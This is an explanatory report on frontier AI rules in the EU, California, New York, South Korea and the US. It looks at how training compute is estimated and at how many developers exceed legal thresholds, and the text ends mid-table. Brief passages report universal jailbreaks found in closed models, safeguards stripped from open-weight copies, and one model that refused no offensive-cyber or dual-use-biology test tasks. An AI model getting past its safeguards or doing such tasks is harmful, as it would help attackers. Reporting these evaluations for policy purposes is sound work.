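# Tracking how many developers reach frontier AI capability and how fast followers catch up

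## Which rules assume few frontier developers, and what exactly they assume

Frontier AI rules are laws and government programmes that put special duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models. The European Union has such rules in its AI Act. California, New York and South Korea have passed their own, and in 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of new models before release. These duties fall on the firms able to build the largest or most capable systems, not on most companies that work with AI. All of the rules are based on the expectation that there are few such firms.

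How many frontier developers there are depends on whether one counts models or the firms that make them, and on where one sets the threshold for the frontier. The threshold could be a fixed amount of compute, the current capability of the best model, or the point at which a model becomes dangerous. These choices give different totals, so a rule that assumes few developers may be right under one count but not another.

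### Compute, capability and who holds the weights

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers use arithmetic to adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

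The threshold in EU law is a total of 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would take about 317 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would take between eleven and twelve days, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. So a developer needs a big data centre, or the money to rent one, to reach the threshold.

Lawmakers care about capability, such as whether a model can find a way into a hospital's computers or help someone make a pathogen. But capability is hard to write into a statute, because nobody can test a model before it exists, and the result of a test depends on who runs it and how hard they try. Training compute is a single number that developers can work out from their own records, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of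 questions and answers from spring 2025, also points out that developers allocate compute before a training run starts. A developer can therefore tell during training that a model will cross a compute threshold, and a supervisor can get involved before the release.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because it measures an input to training. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get different models, and a developer with better methods can get an equally capable model with less. The amount of compute needed to reach a given capability can therefore change over time.

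It also matters who holds the weights once training ends. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* explains that the developer can guard the version it hosts itself, but a user with a private copy can strip the safeguards out, and nobody can recall the weights. Safeguards on closed models can fail too, but the developer can patch the model. The same article reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

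This difference is large for a rule aimed at developers. A supervisor who can influence the developer of a closed model also has some influence over every later use of that model. With an open-weight model, the supervisor can influence the decision to release it but very little after that.

### The European Union's line at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks and that other companies build into their products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of all such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though some of these requirements are relaxed for open-source releases.

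The heavy duties apply to a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models" for short). The Act defines systemic risk by current capability, as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or from models with an equivalent impact. It presumes that a model is in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

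A presumption is weaker than a rule, because the provider can argue against it. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, and it runs as follows:

1. The provider notifies the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The clock can therefore start in the middle of a training run.
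2. With the notification, the provider may argue that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. After a rejection, the guidance says, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. After an acceptance, they fall away from the moment the provider hears of it.
4. The Commission keeps and publishes a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets.

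The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers criteria such as test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

Once a model is in the class, its provider must evaluate it (including with adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft. These duties cover open-source models too, and they apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, though providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August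 2027 to comply.

The clearest official statement of the premise is in the Commission's answers of spring 2025, which say that systemic-risk models are currently "developed by a handful of companies, although this may change in the future". The Commission also pointed to its power to change the threshold if it stops identifying the most advanced models. The Act's duties would still apply if thirty companies developed such models, but the larger number would affect how well the Act works in practice.

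The phrase "a handful of companies" is also imprecise. Systemic-risk models are defined as the most advanced models of the day or their equals, but in practice they are the ones trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the leaders' newest models are far above that threshold, more than a handful of companies could exceed it even if only a handful meet the definition.

### California, New York and South Korea

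Some US states passed laws on frontier models while the federal government hesitated. In a note on the White House's June 2026 order, the law firm Pillsbury cites California and New York as having passed a series of them.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and sets two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a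 framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's two-week notice, so California does not automatically learn that a developer has passed the compute threshold.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for their frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's text, with the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and the duties start on 1 January 2027.

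A spending test covers any developer that pays for a huge training run, including a young company with rich investors and no customers. A revenue test exempts that company from the heaviest duties until it earns money, so the number of firms in the top tier can stay small while the number of firms above 10^26 FLOP climbs. To that extent, the California and New York laws themselves keep the count of large frontier developers low, and that count is a poor measure of how many developers can build models at that scale.

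South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires operators of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks over the life of the system and to set up a way to manage them. The Act left the threshold to a government decree, which set it at 10^26 FLOP. The duty applies regardless of the operator's revenue.

### The White House's voluntary review

The federal scheme defines frontier models by their scores on cyber tests, with no compute threshold. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to build classified tests of AI models' cyberattack and defence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a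 model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that none of this creates a mandatory licence.

The framework that followed is not public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the administration presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at a meeting on 4 August. One source said only a handful of companies were in the room. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By the accounts Nolan gathered, the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, but officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "a risk to national security". Open-weight models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026)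 also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

The gap is strange because, as Nolan notes, Washington worries most about open-weight releases from three Chinese companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It may also help companies that are trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Some developers of open models fear it will hurt them instead, because customers will switch to closed products that have a government seal of approval.

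On 29 September the President and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that verifies the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

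The accord depends more than any other instrument on there being few frontier developers. The AI Act and the state laws cover any developer that crosses a threshold, but the accord covers only the companies that signed it. No Chinese developer has signed, and neither has France's Mistral. If a seventh company builds an equally capable model, the accord won't cover it until someone persuades it to sign.

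People still disagree about how voluntary the review is. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan's readers that it amounts to a "de facto licensing regime". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) makes a similar point from the opposite perspective. It says that one of three frontier AI bills now before Congress, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Such informal pressure works on companies that need the government's goodwill and are few enough for officials to meet together.

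### What fewness does for a rule

Suppose the number of frontier developers went from five to fifty. What would break?

The first assumption is that there are few enough developers for officials to supervise each one individually. Under the EU procedure, each provider notifies the Commission and argues its case, and the Commission weighs the specifics. The Commission also expects its AI Office to be in talks with providers early in development. The American review is even more hands-on, with submitted models reportedly held in high-security environments where officials log access in detail. In a hypothetical case where five developers each submit four models a year and each review lasts the full 30 days, the government would have between one and two models in review at any time, on average. With fifty developers, it would have more than sixteen. The workload grows in proportion to the number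 of developers, but the supply of people who can test a model for dangerous cyber skills probably doesn't.

The rules also put the expense of evaluations, auditors and secure data centres on firms that seem able to pay. The EU identifies these firms indirectly, through its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission put the cost of a training run that size at tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and a company with that much money can presumably pay for safety tests too. California and New York check directly, with the revenue test. If runs of that size become cheap, the EU's method stops working, because the threshold starts to cover small companies, universities and start-ups. The Commission has partly allowed for this by saying that reporting under its code of practice for systemic-risk models should reflect differences in providers' size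 and capacity.

The last assumption, and the reason for the rules, is that controlling a few firms controls the risk. If only five companies can build a model capable of breaking into power grids, and all five test it, guard it and report accidents, the public has a good deal of protection. If a sixth company can build the same model and no rule applies to it, the precautions at the other five still prevent their own accidents but no longer determine whether an attacker can get the capability. This is especially true if the sixth company releases its model's weights.

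Having few frontier developers also creates problems, which tend to get less attention. Nolan reports concern among smaller and open-source developers that a few dominant firms are shaping American rules in private talks, and that the resulting rules will lock in those firms' position. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. So if a rule-maker finds that there are few frontier developers, that supports a targeted rule, but it is also a reason to distrust a rule those developers helped write.

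### Four statements inside one premise

"Only a few developers can build frontier models" sounds like one claim. It is at least four, and each could turn out false without the others:

1. **Few models exceed a fixed compute line.** To test this, estimate the training compute of every notable model and count those above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.
2. **Few developers exceed it.** The test uses the same estimates, grouped by the organisation that trained the model.
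3. **Few developers are near the moving frontier.** The frontier here is the highest capability that anyone has reached at a given date. The test needs a common scale of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One then counts the developers within some distance of the top, in points or in months.
4. **Few developers can reach a given dangerous capability.** This takes tests of specific skills, for instance in hacking or biology, together with the time that followers need to reach a level the leaders have passed and what it costs them to get there.

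The assumption that there are few models can fail even when there are few developers. If six companies each released eight models a year above the threshold, the supervisor would know every developer but have 48 models to oversee, and more paperwork than it could handle. Both counts also depend on the Commission's counting rules. It treats different stages in the development of one model as the same model, which keeps the model count down. But it treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a high bar, but a company that clears it adds to the developer count without ever having trained a model from scratch.

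The second assumption can fail while the third holds, because the EU's compute threshold stays fixed as the frontier advances. If the leaders train at 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, thirty developers might be above 10^25 and only three anywhere near the top. As the Act words its definition, most of the other 27 would not belong in the class. Each of them would still have to notify, and could then argue that its model is not exceptional. The office would spend most of its time on these requests for exceptions.

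Counting training runs can also miss developers. If followers learn to match the leaders with a tenth of the compute, a supervisor could count four developers above the compute threshold and miss ten equally capable ones below it. In that case, the second statement holds and the third is false. EU law addresses this with a power to designate models individually, and the Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or the software that people build around them. But somebody has to notice each model before it can be designated. SB 53 includes no such power.

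The difference between the third and fourth statements matters most for safety. The frontier moves, while the capability needed to do a particular kind of harm stays roughly the same, at least until defences improve. That capability can therefore keep spreading to more developers even if followers stay the same distance behind the leaders. Suppose a model needs a score of 100 on some test before it is of real use in attacking a water utility. The leaders reach that score in January and the followers in October. By the next January, the leaders may be at 130, and there may still be just three of them, so the third statement still holds. But the number of developers with a model scoring at least 100 has grown from three to a dozen.

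Some evidence suggests that this is more than arithmetic. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to The Next Web, the model trailed two leading American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by only a few months on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. This is one evaluation of one model, and doing well on a test is different from carrying out a real attack. Still, with a lag of a few months, the third statement holds if "near the frontier" means level with it, but there is very little time for the fourth.

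The fourth can also hold where the third fails. A dozen developers could score about equally on general benchmarks even if only two or three have put real effort into, say, finding software vulnerabilities, or if none has yet reached a dangerous level of capability.

Different findings would therefore affect different rules. South Korea's compute threshold depends on the first two statements. California's and New York's do too, but their revenue tests keep the top tier small whatever the compute estimates are. The EU uses the second statement as a proxy for the third. The White House bases its threshold on measured capability to do harm, consistent with the fourth. But its tests are classified, so outsiders cannot count the developers above that threshold, and its framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, so the official count may also miss some developers.

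## Estimating the training compute of a model

Developers have records of their own training compute, but everyone else has to estimate it. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Commission's cost figure, keeps a public database of such estimates. If a developer has published a number, as Inflection did for its Inflection-2 model, Epoch copies it. Otherwise, Epoch calculates the number of operations from the model's size and training data if it can. If it can't, it uses the chips and their running time, and when it knows too little for either method, it estimates from benchmark scores.

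### Parameters and data

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass). This takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes about twice as much. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

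Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

A token counts toward the training total every time the model processes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

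Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters, not the total. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion per token. Using the total would overstate its training compute more than thirtyfold.

An estimate based on parameters and training tokens has little room for error if the developer has published both numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, ranks this method ahead of the hardware method, which usually requires a guess about how busy the chips were.

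### Chips and running time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch puts it at around 30–50% for large runs.

Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the run uses 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 30% it uses 7.7 × 10^24, and at 50% it uses 1.3 × 10^25. An analyst who knew the exact number of chips and dates, but not the utilisation, therefore couldn't tell whether the model was above the threshold.

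Outsiders usually have only partial information about a training run. For GPT-4, the news site Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 34%.

Guessing the wrong number format can also double or halve the estimate. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and both Epoch and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

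Sometimes a model's compute can only be estimated from what the training cost. Epoch combined the known cost of training Mistral Large with a cloud provider's prices and estimated its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is barely above the 10^25 threshold, and it depends on an assumption about prices as well as the usual one about hardware utilisation.

### Benchmark scores

Models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so an analyst can work backwards from the scores. Epoch's procedure for language models has four steps:

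1. Collect scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA (two sets of exam-style questions), both for models with known compute and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that relates training compute to score.
3. Find the model's score on each curve and read off the matching compute.
4. Take the median of the results, so that one odd score can't dominate.

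Benchmark scores rise more slowly with training compute as they approach the maximum. Scores on a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved are therefore weak evidence of their compute, since a one-point difference could correspond to a very large difference in FLOP.

Epoch tested the method by removing models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimating each model's compute from the remaining data. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. For Qwen2.5 72B, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, incorrectly placing the model above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

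On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. If the method gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a new model, an error of a factor of 2.2 would put the true figure as low as 6.8 × 10^24 or as high as 3.3 × 10^25. An error of a factor of 5.0 would widen that range to between 3 × 10^24 and 7.5 × 10^25. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that this model is above 10^25 is about two in three. The estimate would have to be around 5 × 10^25 for that chance to reach 95%.

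This matters more because Epoch uses the method for well-known models too. In its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the estimates for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all came from benchmark scores.

### Where estimation now fails

For some of the most important models, none of the three methods works. OpenAI and Google did not disclose enough about o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Epoch to count operations or chip-hours. Both are reasoning models, which spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer. Their scores may therefore relate differently to training compute, so Epoch does not apply its curves to them. Epoch gives no figure for either model, but judges that both are probably above 10^25 because of the models they likely build on and the hardware their developers own.

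Reasoning models also go through a long stage of reinforcement learning (RL) after pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of text. In RL, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. An estimate based on pre-training tokens leaves out the compute used for RL.

RL compute is also harder to count. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides it into generating attempts, updating the weights and running the model that gives feedback, and asks researchers to report the split. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for generating each token, another 2 if the developer compares it with a reference copy of the model, and the usual 6 for training on it, for a total of 8 or 10. Attempts that the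 developer throws away still use the first 2, and outsiders rarely know how many there were.

The hardware method is also hard to apply to RL, because utilisation during RL is poorly known. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training by two Chinese developers. For RL they assumed 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. If an analyst assumes 40% for an RL stage that ran at 5%, the compute estimate for that stage is eight times too high.

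RL used to take so little compute that estimates could leave it out. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. The share was under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored comparably to R1, but Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning examples generated by R1. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL a developer did.

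By 2026, at least one developer had reportedly used more compute after pre-training than during it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor's launch graphic attributed about 85% of the model's total compute to training after the base model. This figure is second-hand, but if it's right, an estimate based only on Kimi K2.5's pre-training would miss most of the compute. In the same proportions, a base model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU's 10^25 threshold, would lead to a final model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

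Analysts can't account for RL compute by adding a standard percentage, because researchers disagree about what the percentage should be. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for RL grows with the total compute budget. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises and then falls, and pre-training always gets the largest share. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord gives a reason to expect limits: RL training typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more compute when it answers.

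Better methods cause the opposite error, making newer models appear to have used more training compute than they did. If a new model needs a third of the compute that older ones needed for the same score, a curve fitted to the older models will give three times the true figure. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it did not estimate a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because that model came out later than the others.

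Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new RL techniques allowed developers to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 outperformed it on many tasks. Ranking the two models' training compute by their scores would therefore probably give the wrong order.

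Part of the difficulty is deciding which compute to count. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one, and Epoch asks whether the small model's total should include the large model's training compute. The same question arises when a developer starts from somebody else's base model. Epoch's database includes the base model's compute in the total and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, but another analyst could reasonably report only the compute the second developer used.

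### How the EU counts

The Commission had to settle these questions because a provider needs to know whether it has crossed the threshold. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but it will base its enforcement on them. The general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the weights, such as RL.

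The compute used to generate synthetic data also counts if the data are not publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, discarded attempts in RL should count, although the guidelines do not mention them specifically. If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, it must also include the compute used to produce those weights.

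Providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access;
- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave);
- exploratory research and failed experiments;
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade attempts in RL;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

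The exclusion for distillation could greatly affect a count of developers. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the private outputs of another model, which took 10^27 FLOP to train. The company has to count the compute that generated those outputs, but not the compute that trained the other model. The small model could stay below the EU's threshold however capable it is.

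Providers should first estimate training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they have to keep tracking compute, because the European Commission counts the provider's later training of the same model toward its total. A long RL stage after release could therefore put an old model above that threshold.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If a provider reports 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25, a range entirely above the threshold. An outsider who got the same estimate from benchmark scores couldn't rule out a figure well below the threshold.

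If a company modifies someone else's model and neither knows nor can estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff under the one-third rule becomes a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, this lowers the cutoff from 2 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore makes companies that build on its model more likely to count as providers too.

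A company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than one-third of the original model's training compute takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission itself. In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to meet this threshold. If Creeta's figure for Composer 2.5 is right, Cursor used more than five times the compute of the base model, about 17 times the threshold.

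### Recording confidence beside each estimate

Epoch AI labels each record by how far off it could be in either direction. The labels describe 90% intervals, and they are wide compared with the distances that matter near a legal threshold:

| Label | Typical evidence | Possible error | Range for an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 | Clear of 10^25 if the estimate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Published figures, or only utilisation missing | 3 times | 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
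| Likely | A further detail missing, such as the number format | 10 times | 1.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | Plausible guesses about chips and running time | 30 times | 5 × 10^23 to 4.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |

Llama 3.1 405B passes the test for a Confident estimate. GPT-4, which Epoch's guide uses as its example of a Speculative estimate, is put at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and does not pass, although few people would bet that its training compute was below the threshold. The labels are crude, partly because each one covers a model's compute, parameters and data together and reflects whichever is least certain.

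It is better to record a range for the compute itself. Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP (10th to 90th percentile) and that of Sora Turbo, a video model, at 10^24 to 10^26. These ranges show that GPT-4o is probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and that Sora Turbo could be on either side.

Each entry should also give the estimation method, the date of the evidence, any base model, and whether the figure includes compute for RL and synthetic data. DataHub's copy of the Epoch database has separate columns for estimation method, utilisation and post-training compute. If the RL compute is unknown, it should be marked as unknown, because readers may take a blank to mean zero.

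The estimation method matters because it can introduce the same error into the estimates for many models. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations to see how their uncertainties combined, and in each one they used the same utilisation and chip price for every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Benchmark-based estimates also share an error. If training methods have improved faster than the curves allow for, every imputed figure is too high, and averaging over many models won't remove the bias. Epoch also warns against using these figures to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the figures are derived from those scores.

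## Counting models and developers above a compute threshold

There is no public register of models above a compute threshold, so counts usually rely on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. The list contains 33 models and stops in mid-2025.

### How Epoch AI searches

Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from leading developers, models at the top of benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. It exhaustively reviewed recent releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance because it knew these companies had enough hardware. It checked the other organisations in its database only briefly.

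Epoch used leaderboards to find lesser-known developers. It took the lowest score among three models known to be at or above the compute threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra) and looked for other models that scored at least as high. For Chinese developers, it used two leaderboards that focus on China, CompassRank and CompassArena, and set a lower bar. It compared scores there with those of models just under the threshold, such as Yi Lightning, and considered every model that outscored them. It then estimated each candidate's compute.

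A search like this finds strong models and popular ones. It could miss a mediocre model that a little-known company trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the AI Act's presumption would still apply to that model.

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had a lot of compute, so Epoch put these models above the threshold. It put two other strong video models, Kling and Seedance, on a separate list of uncertain cases. Epoch found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model that it believed to be above 10^25 FLOP.

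Epoch counts a large model and all releases built on it once, so Llama 3.1 405B and its variants and fine-tunes count as one model. This rule is hard to apply to closed models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 each have an entry, though Epoch thinks both probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the rule would remove both entries.

### The 33 models

This is the whole of Epoch AI's list, grouped by developer. The numbers in brackets are estimates in units of 10^25 FLOP.

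| Developer | Country | Models | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-4 (2.1), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), GPT-4o (3.8), GPT-4.5 (6.4); no figure for GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Sora | 8 |
| Google | US | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6); no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 6 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 3 Opus (1.6), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Claude Opus 4 (15) | 5 |
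| Meta | US | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2, still in training) | 2 |
| xAI | US | Grok 2 (3.0), Grok 3 (46) | 2 |
| Inflection | US | Inflection-2 (1.0), Inflection-2.5 (1.0) | 2 |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8) | 1 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-4 (1.2), GLM-4-Plus (3.6) | 2 |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro (2.5) | 1 |
| Huawei | China | Pangu Ultra (1.1) | 1 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large (1.1), Mistral Large 2 (2.1) | 2 |
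| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Metabrain (1.1) | 1 |

That makes twelve developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, and the seven American developers for 26.

The evidence is weakest for the developers with the most models. Epoch labels nine of its 33 entries "high-precision", and none of them comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Its estimates for Anthropic rely partly on remarks about cost, such as chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no compute figure. Epoch included them because they perform well and both companies had enough compute. That inference is sensible, but an equally secretive company with less compute would end up among the uncertain cases. Without those eight models, the list has 25 entries from the same twelve developers, and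 the top three developers' share falls from 58% to 44%.

The developer count is more sensitive to the models just above the threshold. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Inflection-2.5 is the most doubtful of them. Inflection reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and therefore below the threshold. Epoch assumed the true figure was at least 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25. If all six models were below the threshold, the list would shrink to 27 models and nine developers, since Inflection, Huawei and Aramco have no other model on it.

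The total could also be too low. Epoch identified another 22 models that it believes are under 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out. For some, the confidence interval includes the threshold. For others, there was too little information to make an estimate, but the model's ranking and its developer's resources suggested it might be above the threshold. If all 22 were above it, the total would be 55. That is unlikely, but the possibility is a reason to report the two groups side by side. DataHub's copy of the data has one column for models estimated to be over 10^25 FLOP and another for those that may be.

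### Later models, and the count above 10^26

Epoch AI's later data, which include releases up to December 2025, add at least three models to the list: OpenAI's GPT-5 (an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP), xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25). Epoch AI labels all three estimates Speculative, so each could be off by a factor of 30. Qwen3-Max makes Alibaba the thirteenth developer, although the model's estimate is close to the threshold.

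| Country | Models at 10^25 or more | Developers at 10^25 or more | Models at 10^26 or more | Developers at 10^26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28 | 7 | 2, or 3 with Claude Opus 4 | 1, or 2 with Anthropic |
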